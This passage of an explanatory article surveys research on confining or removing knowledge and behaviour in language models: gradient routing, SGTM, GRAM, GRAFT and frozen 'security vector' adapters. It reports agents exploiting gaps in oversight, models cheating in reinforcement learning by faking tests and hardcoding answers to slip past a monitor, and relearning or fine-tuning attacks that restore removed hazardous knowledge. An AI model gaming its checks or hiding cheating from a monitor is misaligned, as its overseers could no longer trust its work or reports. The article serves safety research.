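Cloud and colleagues next applied the method to a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They trained it on about 13 billion tokens of educational web pages and part of WMDP-bio, a collection of texts about potentially dangerous biology. They chose 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA", "vaccine" and "cell", and routed their gradients to 80 neurons in each of the first eight MLP layers. This time the weight on the other neurons was practically zero, so there were almost no opposing updates.

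After training, they deleted the 80 neurons in each layer and fine-tuned the model on general web pages to repair the damage. They then retrained it for 20 steps on two of the biology texts. The figures in brackets compare each loss with the same model's loss before ablation.

| Text | Before ablation | After ablation | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology texts | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
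| Biology texts, without the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| General educational pages | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

Ablation at first did slightly more damage to general text than to biology. After the repair, the lasting damage was concentrated in biology, where the model gave the correct tokens about 17% less probability than it had originally, compared with 3% less on general text. The second row shows that the damage extended beyond the 20 labelled words to the model's ability to predict the rest of the biology texts.

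However, the model did not have an equal chance to recover on both kinds of text. The repair used about 4 million tokens of general text, while the retraining repeated two biology texts. In a fairer test, the researchers retrained the ablated model on the original mixture, which includes some of the biology texts. The loss on general text returned almost to its earlier value, while the loss on biology stayed about 0.1 above its earlier value. The removal therefore had a real effect, but a weaker one than the first test suggested.

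The bracketed figures also leave out any harm the masks did during training, because the model before ablation had already trained with them. Measuring this harm would require an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data, which the comparison lacks. It also lacks a model trained without the biology texts, which would show how close the method came to filtering those texts out. Shilov and colleagues later made both comparisons for biology in Wikipedia, using parameter-gradient masks on a smaller model.

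### An agent under partial oversight

The last experiment concerned a behavioural tendency rather than knowledge. It used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of the things it does. The model, called an agent, moves around a 5 × 5 grid until it reaches one of two special squares, Diamond or Ghost. The developer wants it to go to Diamond, but can see which square it reached only if that square is under oversight. In each episode, each square is independently under oversight with a fixed probability, such as 4%. The agent can see which squares are under oversight, so it can learn to behave well only there.

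This happened when Cloud and colleagues put the labels into the reward. The agent lost a point for reaching Ghost under oversight and gained one for reaching a square in any other case. It learned to go to Ghost whenever Ghost was closer and not under oversight.

With gradient routing, the agent earned a point for reaching either square, so the labels never influenced the reward. Its first layer contained two experts, and a gate G between 0 and 1 mixed their outputs:

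output = G × Diamond expert + (1 − G) × Ghost expert

If a label showed that the agent had reached Diamond, only the Diamond expert learned from that episode in this layer, and an extra term in the loss pushed G towards 1. The reverse happened for Ghost. If an episode had no label, both experts and the gate learned from it. After training, the developer removed the Ghost expert by fixing G at 1.

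Cloud and colleagues tested the agent in the hardest cases, in which Ghost was closer than Diamond and not under oversight. With 4% oversight during training, the agent reached Diamond 70% of the time. An agent trained only on episodes with a known outcome failed to learn the best route to Diamond when oversight was below 40%, however long it trained. This may be because those episodes were not a random sample of all episodes.

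For another comparison, they let an agent see the true outcome in a random 10% of episodes, which the rules of the environment do not allow. This agent needed three to four times as many training steps to match the gradient-routed agent's performance. It eventually did better than the gradient-routed agent, because the latter still walked into Ghost when Ghost lay on the shortest path to Diamond. The gate was also essential, because without it the experts specialised early in training and then usually lost their specialisation.

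The agent with labels in its reward was a weaker baseline than it needed to be, because its performance rose at first and fell only when it learned to exploit the gaps in oversight. Other researchers reran the experiment and set aside some of the labelled episodes to decide when to stop training this agent. It then did about as well as the gradient-routed agent at most levels of oversight, although slightly worse at 1%. The gridworld experiment therefore shows that masks can use scarce labels without teaching the agent to exploit gaps in oversight, but not that masks are the only simple way to do this.

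#### Capabilities and dispositions

Both experts need to know how to reach a square, and they differ mainly in which square they head for. Cloud and colleagues call knowing how to reach a square a capability, and heading for a particular one a disposition. They expect capabilities to be harder to confine because useful and harmful ones overlap. For instance, a security researcher needs many of the same skills as a criminal hacker. A disposition to attack other people's computers might be easier to separate, since the skills could stay in the shared parameters.

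After a developer ablates the part of a network that holds a disposition, other parts have to act in situations that the removed part used to handle, and training has not prepared them for this. The Diamond expert coped in a small grid, but a more complex model might behave incoherently. Further training could correct that, but it could also bring the unwanted disposition back. This is less of a problem if the developer has confined a capability, because the remaining network lacks what it needs for the behaviour and can safely learn to work without the removed part.

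Ward and colleagues have since extended this approach from the gridworld to language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They route the gradients from detected cheating to a removable adapter.

### Settings, context and lost performance

Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that gradient routing's results are sensitive to its many settings. A developer has to decide which data to route, which region to use and how strongly to mask the rest of the network. The best choices for one model may not suit another. For example, the weight was −0.75 in the story model but almost exactly zero in the virology model. These experiments applied the masks from the start of pretraining, so testing another setting meant training a new model, which is expensive at large sizes. The researchers also tried Expand, Route, Ablate on models that had already been trained, but without success.

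In the language models, the mask for each token depended only on that token, so "cell" had the same mask in a paper on viruses as in a sentence about a prison or a phone. A passage about growing a virus could also contain sentences without any of the 20 tokens, and these would update the whole network. Cloud and colleagues found this simple approach surprisingly effective, but they expect that some behaviours will require masks based on whole passages. Flattery and deception, for instance, have no vocabulary of their own. The researchers had not yet worked out how to choose the data for such broad behaviours.

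The remaining limitation is that masking harms retained performance. In the story model, the loss on retain data rose by 0.08 when forget stories made up 21% of the training data, but hardly at all when they made up 5%. This suggests that confining a rare topic should do little harm. In a later test by Shilov and colleagues, however, the 2024 masks did considerable harm even though biology made up only 3.7% of the text. They applied these masks to their Wikipedia model and compared it with one trained without the biology articles. By the end of training, the masked model had only matched the losses that the filtered model reached about 20% of the way through. When the two models were compared at equal loss on other subjects, masking had also removed no more biology knowledge than filtering.

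## Removing knowledge by masking both passes in pretraining

Filtering out unwanted text before training is simpler than gradient routing. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data, which cut its above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%. But the classifiers used for filtering miss some harmful text and discard some useful text. Filtering also leaves the developer with a single model, so even vaccine researchers can't get the removed knowledge from it.

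Shilov and colleagues designed Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) to outperform filtering when labels are imperfect. SGTM adds a forward mask to the gradient mask and applies the gradient mask in a different place.

### Three streams of training data

SGTM divides the training examples into three streams.

1. **Labelled forget data.** The whole network runs. The program computes every gradient as usual, then sets those of the shared parameters to zero before the update, so only the reserved region learns.
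2. **Labelled retain data.** The program sets the reserved region to zero before the forward pass. The shared parameters produce the output alone, and only they learn.
3. **Unlabelled data.** The whole network runs and learns, as in ordinary training.

The second stream trains the shared parameters to work without the region that the developer will later delete. It can be small because it needs only examples that the classifier classifies with high confidence. In the Wikipedia experiment, it contained a random 10% of the non-biology articles, and the other 90% went into the third stream.

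The reserved region consists of whole attention heads and whole MLP neurons, including the weights that lead out of them. All other parameters are shared by default. A parameter with a gradient of zero can still change, because common optimisers, the programs that apply the updates, also use an average of earlier gradients. Shilov and colleagues give the two sets of parameters separate optimisers so that training can skip one set altogether.

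### The path that activation masks leave open

The 2024 masks block the gradient at a unit's activation. The small two-path network, y = b₁a₁x + b₂a₂x, shows how SGTM's masks differ. All weights are 0.5, the input and the correct output are 1, and the second path is the reserved region.

| Gradient for | Mask on the first unit's activation | Mask on the first path's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0 | 0 |
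| b₁ | −0.25 | 0 |
| a₂ | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| b₂ | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| x, if an earlier layer computes it | −0.125 | −0.25 |

An activation mask still lets b₁ change, because the gradient reaches b₁ before it reaches the mask. In a transformer, b₁ corresponds to the down-projection, the weights that lead out of a neuron. A parameter mask keeps both weights in the first path fixed. If training continues until the output is 1, the first path still contributes 0.25 and the second contributes 0.75. Ablating the second path then removes everything the network learned from the example.

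The other difference, shown in the last row, is that with a parameter mask, earlier layers receive the same gradient as in ordinary training, because the mask acts only after the program has computed all the gradients.

Shilov and colleagues tested how much the open path matters by training a variant of SGTM on Wikipedia with the down-projections left unmasked. This variant ended with a lower loss on retained subjects than the full method, but at equal loss on those subjects, it had removed less biology than either the full method or filtering. The same was true of a variant that also left the attention heads unmasked. In another variant, the shared parameters did not run at all on biology articles. It removed about as much biology as a simple filter at equal retained loss, but needed more training to do so.

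### Separating two languages

Shilov and colleagues first tested SGTM on 1.2 billion tokens of short children's stories in English and Spanish translation, with Spanish as the forget data. The model had 64 million parameters, and in each block they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons. A quarter of the English stories formed the labelled retain stream. To imitate an imperfect classifier, they moved some Spanish stories into the unlabelled stream.

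With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the ablated model predicted Spanish almost as badly as a model that had never seen any. A filtered model using the same labels learned noticeably more Spanish from the 1% that the filter missed. The ablated model was slightly worse at English, about as good as the filtered model had been 80% of the way through training. At equal English loss, the ablated model still knew less Spanish. It also did better in both languages than models trained with the 2024 masks, whatever share of the Spanish was labelled.

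Filtering leaves any Spanish story that the classifier misses in the training data. Across many simulated classifiers, SGTM removed more knowledge of Spanish than filtering did unless the classifier caught every Spanish story. Its advantage was largest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of them. Measurements of leakage and gradients suggest that the reserved region absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled Spanish. However, two languages are unusually easy to separate because they share few words.

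### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Biology is a harder and more realistic case because it shares vocabulary and ideas with medicine, chemistry and other fields. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, using Wikipedia's own topic classifier to label each article. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. The researchers compared SGTM with a weak filter, which left out articles labelled as biology, and a strict filter, which also left out those on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

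Differences in loss are hard to interpret because lowering the loss from 3 to 2 takes far more training than lowering it from 10 to 9. The researchers therefore estimated how much computation an ordinary model would need to reach each loss. The table gives this as a share of the computation in the full training run.

| Model | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
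|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| SGTM, after ablation | 1% | 62% | 95% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge. It kept far more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, but much less than the weak filter. The 1% figure is a slight extrapolation, because the smallest ordinary model used for the estimates took about 2% of the full run's computation.

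The last column shows the loss of general knowledge. Shilov and colleagues give it as 5% in one place and 6% in another, both relative to an ordinary model trained on everything. The loss is larger relative to filtering, because the filtered models trained for the same number of steps and used the steps saved by skipping biology to learn other subjects, so they ended up ahead of the ordinary model. A developer who chose SGTM over the weak filter would get general knowledge worth 95% of an ordinary training run instead of 110%.

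SGTM also had higher biology loss than earlier checkpoints of the filtered models with the same loss on general knowledge, or with the same loss on neighbouring subjects. The higher average came from moderate increases on many biology tokens rather than extreme increases on a few. The researchers found the same pattern when they removed articles on the military and warfare instead of biology.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, used the same model and data and found that the masks also made later unlearning less damaging to other knowledge. They trained six models, applying SGTM for between 0% and 100% of the training steps, and did not ablate the reserved region. The more steps used SGTM, the more clearly the models' final internal states distinguished biology from other subjects. They then used three standard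 methods to make the trained models forget biology. For the same rise in biology loss, the damage to other subjects in the models trained mostly with SGTM was about four times smaller under two of the methods and about 1.3 times smaller under the third. Better separation is a likely cause of the difference, but this has not been proven because the masks may also have changed other properties of the models.

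#### A model that knows biology until the ablation

One training run could in principle provide two models, a complete one for trusted users and an ablated one for everyone else. The default settings work poorly for this. Before ablation, the SGTM model performed only as well on biology as an ordinary model after 15% of its training, presumably because everything learned from the biology articles had to fit in one attention head and 64 neurons per block.

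Shilov and colleagues therefore tried a looser version with 256 reserved neurons per block, in which biology articles could also update the down-projections and the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens). The figure rose to 70% before ablation, with little or no loss in other subjects. After ablation it was 12%, so the looser masks left more biology knowledge in the shared parameters than either filter would have.

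### How fast the removed biology returns

In the relearning test, the ablated and strictly filtered models each needed 350 steps to recover, compared with 325 for the weakly filtered model and 50 for RMU. Those 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology text, about two thirds of the roughly 137 million the developer had set out to remove.

To account for general damage from ablation, Shilov and colleagues started the filtered models from checkpoints as weak as the ablated model. The ablated model's biology loss fell faster than the weakly filtered model's at first, then followed the same path. It stayed above the strictly filtered model's loss for about the first 100 steps. The researchers suggest that SGTM may have removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially, but a substantial part of it deeply enough to keep relearning slow.

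RMU does badly in other studies too. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. As models grew, RMU lost robustness faster than filtering did. For the largest models, though, an attacker needed only 1.5 times as much medical text to undo document filtering as to undo RMU, a much smaller gap than in the Wikipedia test. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested a range of methods for removing capabilities from finished models with up to 8 billion parameters. No method both removed a capability selectively and withstood attack. After gradual edits to a single layer had weakened a model's ability to program in Perl, training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost ability.

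Rathi and Radford's experiments also give masking a stronger baseline to beat. They used a classifier to pick out individual medical tokens and excluded only those from learning, rather than discarding whole documents. For the same damage to medical knowledge, this damaged biology knowledge less than document filtering did. An ordinary model with 1.8 billion parameters could match the medical loss of the best token-filtered model with about 1/7,000 of its usual computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM only with document filters, so its advantage may not extend to token filters.

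### Several removable modules on a shared core

SGTM reserves one region, and its users get either everything or everything except that region. A virologist and a security engineer need different parts of what a model could know. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each restricted subject its own removable module. They call the method gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each MLP layer has a large core and several small modules, which are simply extra neurons, and the layer adds up their outputs:

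output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

Here h is the layer's input, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, GRAM has no learned router. In training, the label on a batch of text sets the m values, and afterwards the developer sets them for each user.

On a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the batch, but the core and the other shared parameters, including the attention heads, learn from it only with a set probability called the auxiliary spread. On general text, the core always runs and learns. It usually runs alone, but with another set probability, one randomly chosen module runs and learns too, so that the core also works well when a module is on.

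SGTM's treatment of labelled forget data corresponds to an auxiliary spread of 0. With a higher value, the core also learns from the restricted text, but separation is weaker. Roland and colleagues measured the effect on models trained on children's stories. They used the compute ratio, which is the fraction of an ordinary model's training after which it reaches the same loss as the model being tested.

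| Auxiliary spread | General topics | Restricted topic, module on | Restricted topic, module off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

They recommend values between 0.3 and 0.5. By comparison, the shared neurons in Ghosal and colleagues' NULL models always learn from every source.

#### Modules compared with filtering

In the main test with stories, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 26 million parameters on two million stories covering 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. To compare this with filtering, they trained five separate models, one on the 44 general topics alone and four on those topics plus one restricted topic each. The table reports compute ratios and also includes MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to make random guesses on unwanted text; LoRA adapters added to a model trained on general topics; and DEMix, which has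 separate experts but no shared core.

| Method | General topics | Restricted topics kept | Restricted topics removed | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

One GRAM model came close to all five filtered models. Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, because most of a story about aliens is ordinary English. The difference is clearer in the models' stories. In one opening, a boy named Samuel wakes to a whirring noise outside his home. GRAM continued with a small glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. DEMix did badly because each expert had to learn English from its own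 topic, and the restricted topics had few stories.

Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, program code and scientific papers. The four restricted subjects, with about 40 million tokens each, were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again roughly matched filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed, using one training run instead of five. It also resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, whereas fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect.

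This relearning test was much milder than the one for SGTM. The attacker had about half a million tokens from each subject, or 1.3% of what the model had trained on, and could repeat them up to 200 times. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more text could restore part of the knowledge, even in a filtered model.

LoRA adapters did about as well as GRAM in this experiment, but worse when several subjects were on at once. GRAM's virology performance stayed the same with all four modules on, although no more than one had ever run at a time in training, so one training run can provide 16 combinations of subjects. Adding up four LoRA adapters made the model worse at everything. GRAM also separated subjects better when half of the text had no labels. The training procedure seems to matter more than the type of module, because in models with 100 million parameters, GRAM performed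 much the same whether its modules were extra neurons or LoRA adapters.

#### Larger models

From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering. With both methods, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, and relearning restored less. The relearning improvement is partly due to the test itself, because the attacker always had half a million tokens while the training data grew a hundredfold. The ratios are also relative to an ordinary model of the same size, whereas a developer worried about misuse cares about absolute ability. Larger models are still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues point out in a summary of the work.

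With the module on, the largest model did better on virology than the trend predicted. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how the training program combined gradients from different kinds of batches, which they made to GRAM only at that size. In a check at 200 million parameters, the same change raised the compute ratio on the retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11. They trained only one model per method at 2 billion and at 5 billion parameters, so they could not measure how much the results at those sizes vary by chance.

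### From loss to capability

The experiments with SGTM and GRAM measured how well models predict text. Higher loss on virology papers is evidence, but not proof, that a model would be less useful for making a virus. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for a meaningful score on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that test knowledge useful for building weapons. Biology also made up more of their data than dangerous material probably would in practice. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on both methods, has not applied GRAM to any of its Claude models or tested it at the scale of the most capable models. The company also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

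Two studies of related methods provide some evidence on capability. Rathi and Radford's filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, so higher loss did accompany lost ability there. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* reports WMDP scores for masks on both passes in models with 26 to 35 billion parameters. These models had already finished pretraining, so the hazardous knowledge was already spread through them, and SGTM's gradient rule alone worked poorly. Removing the reserved experts from one model lowered its accuracy on the biology questions only from about 84% to 68%, where guessing would score 25%.

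Their full method adds the forward mask, extra training for the router, and a round of RMU after the experts are removed. The table shows biology accuracy for Qwen3.5, one of the three models, before and after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions. The researchers had removed life sciences material from these instructions.

| Version of the model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
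|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU alone | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| Experts removed, then RMU | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| The same, with the experts put back during fine-tuning and then removed again | 32.4% | 42.8% |

The researchers emphasise the last row, which is useful to a developer who wants to fine-tune a model before releasing it. But someone who downloads the released model does not have the experts to put back, so the third row describes that case better. In that row, fine-tuning on unrelated text restored more than half of the lost accuracy. Removing the experts helped, since RMU alone left the model at 78.8%, but it did not remove the knowledge permanently. No one has run the same experiment on a model pretrained with SGTM or GRAM, and Roland and colleagues say they do not know whether instruction tuning would strengthen or erode the separation.

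Even if SGTM removed the knowledge completely, a user could paste the missing facts into the prompt, and a capable model might be able to reason with them. Shilov and colleagues note that earlier research found models trained on filtered data vulnerable to this, and they expect the same of SGTM. They therefore see SGTM as one layer of defence among several.

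## Adapters that take up unwanted behaviour in fine-tuning

Most developers start from a pretrained model, when it is too late to mask what the model learned in pretraining. Expand, Route, Ablate had failed on such models in 2024, and one of its developers suspected that it is too late to apply the method once a model's representations of concepts have formed. The same researcher had some hope for adapters, because training an adapter on a frozen model already stores everything the model learns in new parameters.

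An adapter can take up behaviour learned during fine-tuning, but not knowledge already in the frozen model. Ward and colleagues designed Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning (GRAFT) for one such behaviour, cheating in reinforcement learning.

### Why a penalty for cheating can fail

A model trained with reinforcement learning may learn to cheat if cheating can earn a high reward. Developers often use a monitor, a program that flags suspicious attempts, and reduce the reward for those attempts. But any forms of cheating the monitor misses still earn full reward, so training shifts the model towards them.

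GRAFT uses the monitor only to choose which parameters each attempt updates. It never changes the reward, so an attempt gets no extra reward for evading the monitor.

### How GRAFT works

1. The developer freezes the model and adds two adapters of equal size to every MLP layer, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. Each is a small group of extra neurons whose output is added to the layer's own.
2. The model attempts each exercise several times with both adapters on.
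3. If the monitor flags an attempt, only the forget adapter learns from it, with its gradient doubled. Both adapters learn from all other attempts.
4. Between these steps, the model practises with the retain adapter alone on "anchor" exercises, which in the main experiment do not allow cheating. This trains it in the form that the developer will release.
5. After training, the developer removes the forget adapter.

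In the main experiment, each adapter had 64 neurons per layer. Together, the adapters added about 0.7% to the model's 8 billion parameters.

#### The doubled gradient

Both adapters learn from an unflagged attempt, but only the forget adapter learns from a flagged one, so the model as a whole would learn about half as much from flagged attempts. Flagged forms of cheating would then become common more slowly than unflagged forms, and the monitor would influence the model's behaviour much as a penalty does. Doubling the forget adapter's gradient compensates for the reduced learning.

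Ward and colleagues also change the optimiser. Adam, the usual choice, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradients. If most of an adapter's gradients doubled, this estimate would also roughly double, which would cancel the increase. They therefore compute the estimate from the gradients before masking and doubling.

#### The changed baseline

The training method, GRPO, scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same exercise. It subtracts the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

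Suppose a model makes four attempts at a puzzle. The table shows each reward before and after subtracting the mean, leaving out the division.

| Attempt | Reward | Minus the mean of all four (0.75) | Minus the mean of the unflagged two (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged cheat | 1 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| Flagged cheat | 1 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| Honest solution | 1 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| Failed attempt | 0 | −0.75 | −0.5 |

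The retain adapter learns only from the last two attempts. With the usual mean, their values add up to −0.5, so the adapter would mostly learn what to avoid. This would happen repeatedly because successful cheats raise the mean, and Ward and colleagues found that it made the model that remains after removal less stable. GRAFT therefore subtracts the mean of the unflagged attempts, which makes the two values add up to zero. However, when a group has only one unflagged attempt, that attempt's value is zero and the model learns nothing from it.

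#### Why the adapters are not LoRA

Ward and colleagues also tried LoRA adapters, which separated the behaviours less well. Two LoRA adapters on the same weight matrix W both add to it, giving W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ had no rank limit, the loss would have the same gradient for both, and every unflagged attempt would change them in the same way. LoRA's low rank weakens this effect but may not remove it. Adapters made of neurons have their own activations, so they can learn different things from the same attempt. In GRAM, by contrast, Roland and colleagues found little difference between LoRA and neuron adapters, possibly because their modules mostly learned from separate texts.

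### Results on an arithmetic coding task

The main experiment used the number puzzles described earlier, in which the model writes an arithmetic expression and also returns the function that tests it. The model could cheat by returning a test that always passes, by dropping the rule that the expression must use each number once, or by substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor caught every test that always passes but missed every case of the other two cheats.

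Ward and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on examples that included some cheating, so that the model would reliably discover cheating during reinforcement learning. After this fine-tuning, it cheated in 4.7% of its attempts.

| Training | Attempts that cheat |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | about 26% |
| Two adapters without routing, one removed | about 22% |
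| GRAFT, after removal | 1.6% |

With no safeguard, the model faked the test in most attempts. The penalty eliminated this form of cheating, but whatever the size of the penalty, the model learned to ignore the rule about using each number once. A developer who relied on the monitor would have missed this second form of cheating.

With GRAFT, the model faked the test in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on, and the forms of cheating that the monitor missed did not become common. After the forget adapter was removed, the model cheated less than the starting model did. Removing that adapter can't have removed cheating that the frozen model already did, so the retain adapter must have made the model more honest, perhaps because it had learned to solve the puzzles.

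Without routing, both adapters learned from every attempt, and the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts after one adapter was removed. Training on the anchor exercises alone did not teach the model to cheat, but it improved puzzle solving only slightly.

Ward and colleagues measured honest ability on a version of the puzzles that had no test function and so left no way to cheat. The starting model solved 60.2% and the GRAFT model 79.2%, a gain of 19 percentage points, although the paper's main text gives the gain as roughly 16. By either figure, GRAFT did about as well as the best alternatives. The GRAFT results are averages over eight training runs, while those for most other methods are averages over three.

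### Six toy environments

The puzzles involve a single pattern of blind spots. To vary the pattern, Ward and colleagues trained SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, on six simple tasks with harmless stand-ins for cheating. Each task gives extra reward for behaviour the developer does not want, but only on some prompts, which the model could learn to recognise.

| Task | Unwanted behaviour that earns reward | What the monitor misses |
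|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase once | Repeating it several times | Repeats with other words in between |
| Add two numbers | Using "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" | Answers without "indeed" |
| Sort a list | Copying the list unsorted | Copies with other characters in between |
| Answer questions about objects | Using the same four words | Answers with only "indeed" |
| Answer questions about cities | Using the same four words | Answers without "indeed" |
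| Answer questions for a given persona | Using flattering words | Answers without "beautiful" |

Penalising flagged answers, or leaving them out of training, nearly eliminated the forms of unwanted behaviour that the monitor could detect but left high rates of the others. For example, when asked the colour of a banana, the model trained with the penalty consistently put "indeed" in its answer. With both adapters on, the GRAFT model learned the unwanted behaviours without learning which of them the monitor could detect. After the adapter that took up these behaviours was removed, the model showed less unwanted behaviour than models trained with any other method, and it did the intended tasks better than the original model.

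Instead of using separate anchor exercises, GRAFT here trained the retain adapter alone on the same tasks, with a penalty for answers the monitor flagged. These solo attempts were only a fifth of the total, so the retain adapter had much less opportunity than under an ordinary penalty to learn what the monitor misses.

In another test, the monitor missed a random share of the answers it would normally have flagged. GRAFT produced less unwanted behaviour than a penalty whether the monitor flagged all, half, a quarter or a tenth of those answers. Even at a tenth, it often produced much less than ordinary training. But GRAFT often did worse than the penalty at the intended task, and in a harder version of the sorting task the model didn't learn to sort at all.

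GRAFT's success sometimes depended heavily on which forms of the unwanted behaviour the monitor missed. When Ward and colleagues reversed the monitor in the addition task, so that it missed "indeed" and caught the other three words, the GRAFT model showed the behaviour about 60% of the time after removal. Yet GRAFT worked in the task about objects, where the monitor missed the same word. A developer therefore can't tell whether GRAFT will work from the forms the monitor misses alone.

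### How far the cheating spread

A habit of cheating is more dangerous if it carries over to other tasks. Ward and colleagues tested the puzzle-trained models on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode, set up in the same two-file format as the puzzles. The models could again edit the tests. The table shows the share of attempts in which the models cheated, with all kinds of cheating combined.

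| Model | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| No safeguard | 29.2% | 62.9% |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | 7.4% | 39.3% |
| Two adapters without routing, one removed | 3.0% | 24.5% |
| GRAFT, before removal | 8.7% | 39.6% |
| GRAFT, after removal | 1.2% | 9.9% |

Before the forget adapter was removed, the GRAFT model usually cheated on LeetCode by writing the visible test's expected answers into its code. It could not have learned this trick from the number puzzles, which have no hidden tests that such an answer could fail. The forget adapter had therefore learned something broader than the forms of cheating it was trained on, and removing it returned the cheating rate to about that of the starting model. This is direct evidence that a mask can contain unwanted generalisation.

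The anchor exercises came from the same collection as the LeetCode problems, so those problems were not completely new. The retain adapter had been trained to solve such problems honestly, while the forget adapter had never run on them. This may have made the two adapters easier to separate on LeetCode, though removal also worked on HumanEval. The amount of spread varied widely between the eight training runs, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points on LeetCode and almost 8 on HumanEval.

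The cheating spread much less to the five other prompt formats that Ward and colleagues tried. In one, the model could see the LeetCode tests but not edit them, and it still wrote in the expected answers in 40.6% of attempts, compared with 12.3% for the starting model. In the other four, the cheating rate before removing the adapter was within about two percentage points of the starting model's. The habit depended partly on the format of the exercise, and in these four formats there was hardly any spread to prevent by removing the adapter. Removing it also lowered the share of problems solved in these formats by 3 to 7 points, so the adapter held some useful skill too.

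### Supplying the bad behaviour in advance

GRAFT's forget adapter learns to cheat while the retain adapter is learning the task. An older method trains an adapter on the bad behaviour before fine-tuning the model. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, call this adapter a security vector. They froze it and kept it switched on while fine-tuning the model's own weights on new data, then switched it off.

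The method relies on a model learning little from text it already predicts well. If the model gives the next token a probability p, the gradient with respect to that token's score has size 1 − p. A model trained to refuse might give a token in a harmful answer a probability of 0.01, so the gradient is 0.99. The adapter is frozen, so in the terms used for masks, it runs but does not learn. If it raises the probability to 0.95, the gradient falls to 0.05, and the model's own weights change little.

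An adapter trained for the model's original weights might stop working as those weights change. To account for this, Zhou and colleagues prepared the adapter by alternating between several steps of training it and one step of training the model on harmful examples, so the adapter also learned to work with slightly altered weights.

The method was tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which normally refuses harmful requests, using a LoRA adapter trained on 100 harmful examples. Another model rated how harmful the answers were, and the table shows the share rated at the highest level, averaged over three sets of harmful questions.

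| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the frozen adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 23% | 0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 47% | 0% |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 55% | 0% |
| 10 examples that teach complete obedience | 60% | 0% |
| 100 invented personal profiles | 4% | 0% |

The adapter did not prevent the model from learning other things. The model recalled every profile correctly after fine-tuning on the profiles and 1,000 harmful examples together. After fine-tuning on the obedience examples, it called itself an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" but still refused to explain how to shoplift.

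The protection weakened when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the model at five times the learning rate they had used for the adapter. Training the adapter at the higher rate restored the protection. A frozen adapter can therefore fail if fine-tuning moves the model's weights too far from the weights the adapter was trained with.

### Inoculation prompting

A developer can also use a sentence in the prompt to supply the bad behaviour during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers all in Spanish and in capital letters. They put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example. When they removed this instruction after training, the model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. With a training instruction about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal lettering.

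They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Security vectors work on the same principle, but use an adapter instead of text.

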